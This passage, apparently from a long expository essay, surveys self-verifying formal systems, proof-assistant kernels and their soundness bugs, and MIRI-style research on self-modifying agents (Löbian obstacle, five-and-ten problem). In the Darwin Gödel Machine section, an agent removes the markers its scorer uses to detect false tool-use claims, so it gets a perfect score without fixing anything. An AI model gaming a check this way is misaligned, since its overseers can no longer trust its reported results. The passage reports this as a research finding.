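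Willard's theories can include their own consistency as an axiom, which makes the proof of consistency one line long. If Peano arithmetic were extended with the axiom "this system, including this axiom, is consistent", the resulting system would prove its own consistency and hence a contradiction. Willard's theories remain consistent with such an axiom, but the proof that they do uses ordinary arithmetic, which the theories lack. Someone who believes the axiom for a good reason therefore relies on a stronger system.

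These theories can contain strong theorems, and one can add true statements of the form "every number passes this mechanical test" without making them inconsistent. But a reasoner confined to one of them could never prove in general that any two numbers can be multiplied, which is a lot to give up for a statement of consistency that was already an axiom.

### Consistency up to a given length

Pavel Pudlák kept the system strong but limited the claim it has to prove. Let Con(n) be the statement that the system T has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer. If T is consistent, it can prove Con(n) for any given n by checking every string of up to n symbols. Such a proof quickly becomes too long to write out as n increases, because the number of strings grows exponentially.

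In 1986 Pudlák proved that much shorter proofs exist, with a length that grows only like a fixed power of n. He also proved that the length must grow at least as fast as some smaller positive power of n. The following year he narrowed the gap for suitable systems with finitely many axioms, showing that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at most n symbols and at least n/(log n)², up to constant factors. When n is a million and the logarithm is base 2, these expressions equal one million and about 2,500.

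Adding T's consistency as an extra axiom allows a much shorter proof than T can give on its own. The proof substitutes n into the general statement, so it is not much longer than n written in digits.

This is useful to a reasoner with a limited lifetime. If it will never write a proof longer than a billion symbols, it doesn't need to know that longer proofs are free of contradictions, and a proof of Con(1,000,000,000) covers every proof it will write. But writing the proof of Con(n) may take a large part of the reasoner's capacity, and it has to choose n in advance. Con(n) also guarantees only consistency, not soundness.

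### Assertible instead of true

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) uses assertibility in place of truth. It adds to Peano arithmetic a predicate A, where A(φ) means that φ is assertible, roughly that there is a legitimate ground for stating it. Within this system, one can argue that the axioms are assertible and that the rules lead from assertible statements to assertible ones, and so conclude that everything the system proves is assertible.

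An obvious threat is the sentence S, "this sentence is not assertible". Suppose S holds. A statement that holds is assertible in Weaver's sense, so S is assertible, which contradicts S. This refutes S, and the refutation is itself assertible. In ordinary logic, refuting "S is not assertible" would prove that S is assertible. S and its refutation would then both be assertible, and so would a contradiction. Weaver uses intuitionistic logic for assertibility, which does not assume that a statement is either assertible or not. The refutation then shows only that S cannot be shown to be unassertible, so this argument no longer makes a contradiction assertible.

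The system can prove, in a single theorem, that everything it proves is assertible. A doubter would also want a proof that everything assertible is true, which the system can't give. If it proved both □φ → A(φ) and A(φ) → φ for every φ, it would also prove □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove everything. Weaver's result is also about systems whose arithmetic is in fact sound, and somebody has to check that condition from outside the system.

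### One statement or infinitely many?

Sergei Artemov argues in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem is mistaken, and that Peano arithmetic does prove its own consistency. The theorem concerns a single formula, "for every x, x is not a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov replaces it with an infinite series of statements: "0 is not a proof of 0 = 1", "1 is not a proof of 0 = 1", and so on, where the numbers stand for sequences of formulas. He thinks this series is closer to what David Hilbert, who first called for consistency proofs, had in mind.

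Artemov calls a proof of such a series a selector proof. It has two parts. The selector is a program that, given n, produces a proof in Peano arithmetic of the nth statement. The verifier is one finite proof in Peano arithmetic that the selector succeeds for every n. Mathematicians routinely use this format, for example when they prove a law of logic for all formulas by describing how to derive it for any given formula.

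No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical statements, but for each level of complexity there is a formula that defines truth for statements up to that level. Given a derivation, his selector finds a level high enough for every formula in it. It then writes out a proof that the axioms in the derivation are true by that level's definition and that each rule preserves truth. Since 0 = 1 is not true by that definition, the derivation doesn't end with it. These steps are routine enough that Peano arithmetic can prove the selector works for every derivation.

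The mathematics is correct and consistent with Gödel's theorem. For every x, Peano arithmetic proves that it *has a proof* that x is not a proof of 0 = 1, but it does not prove that for every x, x is not a proof of 0 = 1. Getting from the first to the second would require a single step that accepts infinitely many statements as true because Peano arithmetic proves them.

Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied to the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck's objection that the first statement is far too easy to prove. Let T be any system that contains basic arithmetic, and let n be any number. If n is a proof of 0 = 1 in T, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including that n is not a proof of 0 = 1. If n is not such a proof, T can confirm this by calculation. Either way, T proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1. The argument works even when T is Peano arithmetic with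 the extra axiom 0 = 1.

Artemov answered that Heck had mistaken a notion Artemov rejected for his real proposal. Heck (2019) replied in a further message that Artemov's proof for the real proposal is an informal version of the same statement, and that formalising it is straightforward.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, discusses the objection at more length. He turns Heck's argument into a selector that uses a contradiction if it finds one and otherwise does the calculation. He calls this selector pathological because it meets the formal definition but does not correspond to a real proof of consistency, whereas his own comes from a meaningful argument about truth. He adds that the standard view also needs a judgement of this kind. J. B. Rosser defined a contrived notion of proof, in which a proof of a statement counts only if no earlier proof refutes that statement. Many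 systems prove their own consistency in this sense, but logicians set those results aside because the formula doesn't capture what consistency means.

That is a fair point about the standard view, but it doesn't help with self-verification. If inconsistent systems can also have a formal certificate, having one is no evidence of consistency. The evidence has to come from the informal argument, which persuades only readers who already accept the axioms of Peano arithmetic as true. The individual statements in the series are also weaker than they sound. Quiz could already check that a particular derivation didn't end with 0 = 1 just by reading its last line, but it lacked an assurance about the derivations it hadn't produced yet.

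Selector proofs are still useful for finding the limits of what a system can prove about consistency. Artemov explains that Gödel's theorem rules out a selector proof in which all the individual proofs draw on the same finite set of axioms. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire observed in 2019 that Peano arithmetic cannot give a selector proof of consistency for the system formed by adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" to Peano arithmetic, or for any stronger system. Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) shows, however, that Peano arithmetic can give such proofs for certain systems that extend it with "slow consistency", a weakened form of the usual consistency statement.

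### Proof checkers that check themselves

The same limits apply to working software. A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. A small part of the program, the kernel, usually does the checking, so that a bug elsewhere can't let a false theorem through. Trust in a kernel depends on whether its rules are sound and whether its code follows them. Gödel's theorem restricts only proofs that the rules are sound.

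The kernel of HOL Light, which uses a system called higher-order logic, is about 400 lines of code. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of that kernel, leaving out its mechanisms for introducing definitions. He could not prove the full system consistent inside itself, so he proved two related results. HOL Light proves the consistency of its own logic without the axiom of infinity, which says that an infinite collection exists. HOL Light with an added axiom that supplies a larger universe of sets proves the consistency of the full logic. In both cases, a stronger system proves the consistency of a weaker one. The proofs are about an imperfect model of the code, as Harrison admitted, but almost any serious mistake in the rules would have made them fail.

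In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar came closer to the endorsement that Löb's theorem rules out. They built a tool for the related assistant HOL4 that produces theorems of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". They assume that a very large infinite set, called a large cardinal, exists. They use this assumption to construct a model of higher-order logic inside higher-order logic, and show that φ means the same inside the model as outside. Whatever the logic proves is true in the model, so φ holds if it is provable. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem because "provable" refers to proofs that don't use the large-cardinal assumption, while the endorsement does use it. They also extended the method, with an infinite series of such assumptions, to programs that replace themselves.

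In the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, every statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so the kernel, which checks proofs, is a type checker. *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) presents a type checker for most of Coq's kernel, written in Coq, with a proof in Coq that it follows the official rules. The proof assumes strong normalisation, the property that simplifying a well-typed program always ends. Strong normalisation would imply that Coq is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem Coq can't be expected to prove it. The 2020 version also assumed several other properties, including some that Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent Coq from proving. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) reports proofs that simplification preserves types and that the checker is complete as well as correct, but it still assumes strong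 normalisation.

Users of Coq have reason to care about its code as much as its logic. Sozeau and colleagues note that the theory has been very stable, but that people have found about one critical bug a year in its implementation.

Less has been proved about Lean, the proof assistant used for much recent formal mathematics. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a second checker for Lean, written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the original checker. Carneiro has proved that its main functions follow a formal version of Lean's rules. Parts of the work are unfinished, including inductive types, which define objects such as numbers and lists by how they are built, and the function that adds new definitions and theorems. The proof also relies on conjectures about the typing rules. Carneiro had published proofs of some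 of these conjectures, but then found an error in a lemma.

Carneiro doesn't try to prove that the checker always finishes. That would be false for Lean, because some well-typed expressions make the simplification run forever. The checker stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds, which is enough for Mathlib. The theorem is only that whatever the checker accepts is correct under Lean's rules. Carneiro had earlier proved on paper that those rules are consistent if a strong form of set theory is. Lean 4 has since added features that this proof doesn't directly cover, and according to the summary of a January 2026 talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, nobody had formalised the soundness proof.

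### Evidence that isn't a proof

Even if a system could prove its own soundness, the proof would be weak evidence, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that one. A proof in Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic is consistent would be cause for alarm, since by Löb's theorem Peano arithmetic would then also prove 0 = 1.

There is plenty of better evidence for Peano arithmetic. Its axioms state familiar facts about counting, mathematicians have used it for well over a century without meeting a contradiction, and Gentzen proved it consistent from different principles. A reasoner that relies on Peano arithmetic can have all of this evidence, but no one, including the reasoner, can turn it into a theorem of Peano arithmetic. How the reasoner should express its confidence as a probability is a separate problem, and so is whether it can know that the sound program it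 is examining is its own.

Attempts at self-verification are evidence of this kind, because they can fail. While trying to verify one of Lean's optimisations, Carneiro found that he couldn't prove a simple claim about it. The kernel used a fixed number of bits to record which variables an expression contained. If someone nested an expression about 17 million layers deep, the record overflowed and the kernel treated the expression as having no variables. This made it possible to derive a contradiction. The developers fixed the bug, which ordinary tests were unlikely to trigger.

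A partial verification gives little assurance about the parts it leaves out. According to release notes from Lean (2026), on 22 July 2026 the developers fixed another bug that allowed a malicious program to get a proof of a falsehood past the kernel. Patrick Hulin had found it with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later they fixed a more serious bug, which Kumar had discovered. It came from a missing check for certain inductive types (Lean, 2026). It also affected Lean4Lean, in an area that Carneiro had listed as unverified.

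An independent checker called nanoda, written in another programming language, made the missing check. But Kumar constructed a false proof that both the official kernel and an older version of nanoda accepted, by exploiting two unrelated bugs, one in each. The developer quoted in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* concludes that checking with a second kernel still works, provided that both are up to date. The false proof needed both bugs, and the nanoda developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported the one in Lean.

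## What goes wrong when an agent decides by proving things about itself?

An agent that acts only on proofs may turn down a harmless improvement to its own program, or take five dollars when it could have had ten. Both failures result from Löb's theorem, and they can happen even if the agent has its own complete program text and never makes a mistake in its reasoning.

### An agent that cannot approve its own copy

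Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the first of these failures in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A tiling agent approves building agents very similar to itself, which in turn approve building more similar agents, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

The paper's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains why such an agent might want proofs. Suppose each change to an agent's code has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrecking its goals. The goals then have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand changes. Tests of average performance are poor at detecting such small risks. With proofs, the risk doesn't build up from one change to the next, because if the axioms are true, every theorem is true.

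Imagine a computer that controls the gates of a dam. It takes an action only after finding a proof, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, meaning that it won't flood the town downstream. Replacing its own program is also an action, so the same rule applies. An engineer offers it a new program that uses T and follows the same rule but finds proofs twice as fast.

By reading the new program, the controller can prove that the program will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe, written □Safe(b). To approve the program, the controller must conclude Safe(b) from □Safe(b), so it needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions that it already proves safe. The controller would have to prove the new program's actions safe one by one, in advance, so it rejects the program.

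This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. The engineer, who believes that T is sound, can immediately conclude that the new program is as safe as the old one, but the controller can't, even though it has the full text of both programs.

Weaver, whose work on assertibility was partly a response to this problem, points out that approving a single action is easier than delegating. If another program recommends opening gate 3 and supplies its proof, the controller can check the proof and open the gate. To delegate, the controller must accept every judgement the other program might make, before it has made any. Weaver's simplest solution is to let the other program prove theorems but not act. At the dam, the engineer could install the faster search and have the old checker verify its proofs before any gate moves. That would work well, but the controller could never replace the checker.

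### Why the trust runs out

The controller can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T+1 be T with extra axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 do the same for T+1, and so on. A controller that uses T+5 can approve a successor that uses T+4, which can approve one that uses T+3, and so on. The fifth successor uses plain T and can't approve another agent that uses T.

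Starting with a stronger system only delays this. An agent could start with a system that contains T+n for every whole number n, but it would have to give its successor a specific T+n. If it chose T+1,000,000, the chain would end after a million more steps. Logicians extend the numbering past the whole numbers with ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so those chains end too.

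Each generation can also prove less than the one before. In the hydra game, Hercules cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and he always wins eventually, whichever heads he cuts. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. Adding the assumption that Peano arithmetic is sound makes the general result provable. If an agent has this assumption but passes on only Peano arithmetic, its successor can't prove that Hercules always wins, although the agent can.

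### Two repairs and their odd beliefs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an endless chain of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each system justifies trusting the next one but none justifies trusting itself. The simplest version, which gives Tₙ the axioms "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ", fails because T₀ can prove that adding 1 to every index turns any T₀ proof into a T₁ proof. T₀ then proves that all its own theorems are true, so by Löb's theorem it proves everything.

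The repair is to put a condition on each axiom. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory", where set theory means the Zermelo–Fraenkel system. The axioms of Tₙ become:

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ)

If set theory is consistent, a calculation confirms ψ(n) for any particular n, so each agent can use its axioms to approve a successor. But the argument about adding 1 to every index now requires ψ(n) for all n, which amounts to the consistency of set theory, and T₀ can't prove that. Every agent in the series still uses a system at least as strong as T.

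The drawback is that T₀ proves the statement I, "set theory is inconsistent". If I is false, every condition ψ(n) holds, so the index argument works and any T₀ proof of I would make I true. This reasoning can be formalized in T₀, so T₀ proves □₀I → I, and by Löb's theorem it proves I. A dam controller that used T₀ would therefore be certain that set theory contains a contradiction, although as far as anyone knows it does not.

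The other repair uses a single system with a symbol k, which stands for a natural number the agent knows nothing about. The new axiom is that if k is greater than 0 and the system proves φ, then φ holds with k replaced by k − 1. Each use of the axiom therefore lowers the number in the conclusion by 1. For example, if k is greater than 0 and the successor proves that an action will keep the town safe for k steps, the controller can conclude that it will keep the town safe for k − 1 steps.

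We can prove by induction that this is consistent. When k is 0, the axiom is true because its condition fails. Suppose all the axioms are true when k is n. Then everything the system proves is true when k is n, which makes the new axiom true when k is n + 1. So an outsider can take k to be as large as they like. But the agent can never rule out that k is 0, in which case the axiom no longer lets it trust what the system proves. It's also unclear what k would mean to an agent that believed these axioms, since k doesn't correspond to anything about a dam.

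Weaver calls such constructions "clever" but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". According to the announcement of the tiling paper, the work is very far from how a realistic AI would operate. In its chess analogy, someone who couldn't say how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power would be too confused about the game to build a chess computer with limited power. The analogy gives a reason to study the simple case, but it doesn't show that real agents will meet the same obstacle.

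The difficulty extends beyond agents that use Peano arithmetic. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers model rational agents with standard logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these logics become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referential sentences. They assume that agents know the consequences of what they know, and that when agents know something, they know that they know it. These assumptions closely match the properties of □ used in the proof of Löb's theorem. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

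### Trusting a successor without predicting it

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argued in 2015 that if the controller got round the obstacle by predicting and checking each of its successor's actions, it would defeat the purpose of building a better successor. According to MIRI's *New report*, which summarises their paper, an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent building a smarter successor therefore has to reason about it in more abstract terms, which Fallenstein and Soares call Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

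*Vingean reflection*, an article by Yudkowsky, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they understood how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win. In the formal work, this becomes a rule that an agent may reason about "every action the successor takes" but not about particular actions. The dam controller obeyed this rule when it proved that the new program would act only on proofs, but it failed at the next step.

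People trust their later selves in this way all the time. Demski and Garrabrant note that someone driving to a new city plans the route but not each step. Standard decision theory has trouble representing this kind of trust because it assumes that agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs. If such an agent knows that its later self will act rationally, it also knows exactly what that self will do.

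An agent that trusts its future selves too easily faces another problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, and any day will do. It reasons that tomorrow's self will either press the button or leave it to a later self that will, so it does nothing today. It reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button. An acceptable theory has to allow enough trust for delegation while avoiding both this endless delay and the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem.

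### Can an agent simply choose successors it can check?

People who verify software object that undecidability seldom stops them in practice. No program can decide, for every possible successor, whether it is safe, but an agent can choose successors that are easy to check. The dam controller could sort all combinations of water level and gate position into a few hundred classes, list every move between classes that the new program might cause, and confirm that no sequence of moves leads to a flood. People also make reasonable predictions about their own behaviour without formal proofs, and Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this.

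Defenders of the research reply that the obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability. They started from the policy of accepting only changes that come with a proof, and they don't mind losing some safe changes that lack one. They worry about long chains of successors. An agent that approves its first successor can't inspect the millionth, which a far more capable agent will build on principles that nobody knows yet. It has to rely on a general argument that each agent in the chain builds only safe successors because it reasons correctly about them, and Löb's theorem blocks this kind of argument. The defenders also doubt that informal human judgement is reliable enough for billions of changes to one's own mind.

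The objection holds for the dam, and for any agent whose successors remain simple enough to analyse directly. The defenders are right that such an analysis doesn't extend to designs that don't exist yet, but they admit that their only concrete examples are toy agents that reason by proof. They expect that a self-improving AI would need something like proofs to be confident enough in its changes, but they haven't shown this.

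### Five dollars or ten

An agent can also get into trouble by proving things about the decision it is making now. In the five-and-ten problem, it can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant give it a program that works like this:

```
Search for proofs of statements of the form
    "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y".
If the search finds one where x is greater than y, take 5.
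Otherwise, take 10.
```

The search has a time limit, and x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. The agent knows its own program and that it will get whichever amount it takes. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the five, even though it seems certain to take the ten.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
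2. Then the search finds a proof with x greater than y, and the agent takes 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take 10, so the second half is true as well, because in ordinary logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.

This proves □P → P, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof. The agent finds the proof, compares 5 with 0, and takes the five dollars.

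P is true, so the agent hasn't made a logical error. It takes 5 because it has proved that taking 10 would bring nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent needed to know what would have happened if it had acted differently, but it can't learn that from an ordinary "if" statement about an action it doesn't take. More thinking won't correct the mistake, because the agent never takes the 10, so it never sees what it would have got.

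Demski and Garrabrant admit that the program is slightly rigged, because it takes 5 when it finds a suitable proof and 10 by default. A fairer agent would accept any proof about the results of both actions, trying the shortest proofs first, and then take the action with the better proven result. It would take the 10 here, because the correct proof is very short. But if a complicated program with the same results handed out the money, the correct proof would be longer, while a spurious one might stay short, and the agent could find the spurious one first.

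Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't automatically solve the problem. An agent would normally calculate the value of taking 10 as the value it expects given that it takes 10. If it is certain that it won't take 10, this calculation divides zero by zero. If it has a little doubt, it can do the calculation, but the answer can still be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps turning left.

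### Doing the opposite of what one proves

A better repair for agents that use proofs is a rule sometimes called "playing chicken with the universe". Before considering the money, the agent searches for a proof of which amount it will take. If it finds a proof that it will take 5, it takes 10, and if it finds a proof that it will take 10, it takes 5. Ismael's box with the two lights responds to predictions in the same way.

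Suppose this search covers all proofs up to length N and finds a proof that the agent will take 5. The agent then takes 10, and the formal system can prove this by following the calculation, so the system proves a contradiction. A consistent system therefore has no proof of length N or less that the agent will take 5, or that it will take 10. A longer proof of the agent's actual choice does exist, because the agent's program always finishes and the whole calculation can be written out, but the agent can't find that proof before it acts.

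This blocks the spurious proof. The agent can easily prove that if it takes 10, it gets 10. If it could also prove that if it takes 10, it gets 0, the two proofs together would show that it doesn't take 10, and so that it will take 5. As long as the search for proofs about the money is somewhat shorter than N, the search for predictions would have found this combined proof, but finding it is impossible. So the agent finds only the correct values and takes the 10. It does so by preventing itself from knowing its present choice until it has made it.

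Demski and Garrabrant describe a probabilistic version of this rule, in which an agent that is too sure of its next action takes a different one. If it faces similar choices often enough, it tries each option occasionally and can learn the results. But an action may have different results when it is taken unpredictably than when it is a habit. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but the interviewer would reject an agent with a settled tendency to steal. An agent that learned only from random thefts would therefore overestimate the value of stealing.

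### Proving a change or testing it

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is the best-known design for an agent that rewrites itself based on proofs. It runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a search for proofs, and its axioms describe its hardware, its own code and its environment. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the proofs are about expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. When the machine proves that switching to a new program has a higher expected utility than carrying on, it switches. It can replace any part of its software, including the proof search.

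Hibbard points out that the proof can't provide certainty about the world, because the machine must first assume how likely different environments are. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's announcement criticises Schmidhuber's switching rule as "underspecified". To compare switching with continuing, the machine has to evaluate what each version would do later, including any further rewrites. If it tries to do this by proving in general that its later proofs will be sound, it faces the Löbian obstacle again.

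Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues dropped the proofs in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) because, they argued, proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. Their system is a coding agent that edits its own code and then tests the result. The language model stays fixed, and the agent changes the surrounding program, such as its tools for viewing and editing files and its way of working through a task.

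The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent looks at records of tasks it failed, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. The copy attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive because a later improvement may build on one of them.

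After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from public projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. So an agent can improve itself substantially without proving anything about itself. This is partly because changing its own code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming also tends to get better at improving itself. In other fields, getting better at the task may do little to help an agent improve itself.

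Good scores don't guarantee that a change is safe. A change that causes a disaster in one task out of a thousand has about an 82 percent chance of getting through 200 test tasks without causing one. An agent can also raise its score without improving. In one experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to reduce false reports of tool use, in which an agent claims to have run a test that it never ran. One agent removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect these reports, and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

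In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) lets a language model, a person or a search program freely propose a change together with a proof, and a small trusted checker decides whether to admit it. Amin demonstrates this with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rules users can change while it is running. Each change needs a proof, checked in Lean, that everything that worked before still gives the same result. One admitted change makes the expression (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, mean multiplication and give 24. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

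The conditions for admitting changes can also change, but only if the change passes a similar gate one level up. The Lean checker stays outside the system that is changing, much as Weaver's solution kept the old checker in charge of the dam. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the system never has to verify the checker. The guarantee covers only the property that the proofs establish, and preserving old results is much easier to define than preserving an agent's goals.

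### Trust without proof

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport replace proof with expected utility. They say an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning in the same way, so they hoped to find simpler results than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's. They present their theorems as preliminary sketches.

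Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to before learning one's situation. One version uses a single calculation to choose a complete policy, which is a list of responses to every possible situation. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If only behaviour affects the results, both policies are equally good, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already settled every response has no later decisions to trust.

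The other version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can give an agent a reason to change how it decides. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other turn, it presses red on this one too and gets $5. It would have got $10 if it had modified itself beforehand to always press green.

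Demski and colleagues prove that, if such conflicts don't arise and some other assumptions hold, this agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself. It doesn't need to know what its later self will do, only that it will follow the same decision rule. This partly meets the requirement that the agent trust its later self without predicting it. But the proof covers only modifications that each change the response to a single situation, and it assumes that the agent never underestimates the value of its later choice. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and they admit that it comes close to breaking the requirement.

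A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to be wrong about this value. If the agent underestimates it, a modification can look better than it should by at most the size of the underestimate. Under further conditions, the average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. Large errors can still happen occasionally, though, and a single one may be enough to make an agent that can rewrite its own goals adopt bad ones.

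## Can a machine know which program it is?

A machine can know exactly which program it is, but not if it also knows that everything it knows is true. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own full text, but it may not know that the text is its own. It could have two program texts in memory, its own and another program's, and be unable to tell which was which.

### Benacerraf's reply to Lucas

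In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorems that the mind is not a machine. For any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a true sentence that the machine cannot prove, and Lucas claimed that a human mind can see that this sentence is true. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, Benacerraf (2003) replied that Lucas would need to know the machine's program, because the sentence depends on it. If Lucas were given the machine in a sealed box and saw only its output, he might have no way to find the sentence. He would be in the same position if he were a machine himself and didn't know his own program.

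Benacerraf imagines a person who proves only truths and can prove that they do. Suppose this person is a machine with program W, and can prove both that W includes basic arithmetic and that they can prove everything W prints. They can then prove that W is consistent. But W prints everything they can prove, so it would print a proof of its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Lucas would say that the person is therefore not a machine. Benacerraf concludes only that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

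The argument also covers copies. If the person studied the program of an identical machine without noticing the resemblance, they still couldn't prove both of those things about it. But the argument applies only to descriptions that reveal the program. A machine could know that it was running the program on the disk in the top drawer, as long as it couldn't read the disk.

Gödel had made a similar point in a 1951 lecture, which Koellner discusses in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018). Gödel said that if the mind were equivalent to a finite machine, it would be "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and people would mistake this inability for the mind's boundlessness.

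In an appendix, Benacerraf pointed out a problem with his own premises, which the sentence "I cannot prove this sentence" illustrates. I prove only truths, so if I could prove the sentence, it would be true, and I couldn't prove it. Therefore I can't prove it, but that is what the sentence says, so I have just proved it. This contradiction doesn't depend on my being a machine, so the premises need repair before anyone can draw conclusions about machines from them.

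### An idealised knowing machine

The logician William Reinhardt studied the question in epistemic arithmetic, which adds a symbol K to Peano arithmetic. Kφ means "the machine knows φ". K attaches directly to a sentence rather than to its code number, so the language has no direct way to express "I do not know this sentence". This blocks the contradiction in Benacerraf's appendix.

In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, Alexander (2018) describes a machine's knowledge as the list it would produce if someone asked it for everything it knows in this language and let it run forever. The list might include "1 + 1 = 2" and "K(1 + 1 = 2)". Logicians usually make the following assumptions about such a machine.

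| Assumption | In symbols |
|---|---|
| It knows logic and arithmetic | Kφ, if φ is logically valid or an axiom of Peano arithmetic |
| It knows what follows from what it knows | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) |
| It knows that it knows | Kφ → KKφ |
| It knows only truths (factivity) | Kφ → φ |

A machine can be factive without knowing it, just as Peano arithmetic is sound but can't prove that it is. A machine knows its own factivity if K(Kφ → φ) holds for every sentence φ.

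Let Wₑ be the set of everything that program number e prints. A machine knows its own code if, for some particular e, K(Kφ ↔ φ ∈ Wₑ) holds for every φ. In words, it knows that program e prints exactly the sentences it knows.

### Why it cannot know both

For any program e, Gödel's method produces a sentence G that means "program e never prints this sentence". Arithmetic proves G ↔ G ∉ Wₑ, where Wₑ is the set of sentences that e prints. Suppose program e prints exactly what a factive machine knows, where "factive" means that everything the machine knows is true. Suppose also that the machine knows its own code and knows that it is factive.

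1. K(KG → G), because it knows its factivity.
2. K(G ∈ Wₑ → KG), because it knows its code.
3. K(G ∈ Wₑ → G), from lines 1 and 2.
4. K(G ∉ Wₑ → G), by arithmetic.
5. KG, from lines 3 and 4, because G follows whether or not program e prints it.
6. G, from line 5 by factivity.
7. G ∈ Wₑ, from line 5, because program e prints everything the machine knows.
8. Not G, from line 7 by the definition of G.

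Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Reinhardt first proved a result of this kind. These steps rearrange a shorter proof by Alexander and don't use the assumption that the machine knows that it knows.

The problem is line 3, which means that the machine knows program e is truthful about G. Because of what G means, this amounts to knowing G. So no factive machine of this kind can know that its own program prints only truths, even if it doesn't recognise the program as its own. "I am program e" and "I know only truths" together imply that program e prints only truths, so the machine cannot know both.

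### Knowing that one is truthful

Reinhardt stated the two kinds of self-knowledge for properties of numbers. Let φ be a formula about a number x, such as "the xth Turing machine runs forever". The first formula below is Reinhardt's schema, and the second is what he called the strong mechanistic thesis.

∃e K∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ Wₑ)

K∃e ∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ Wₑ)

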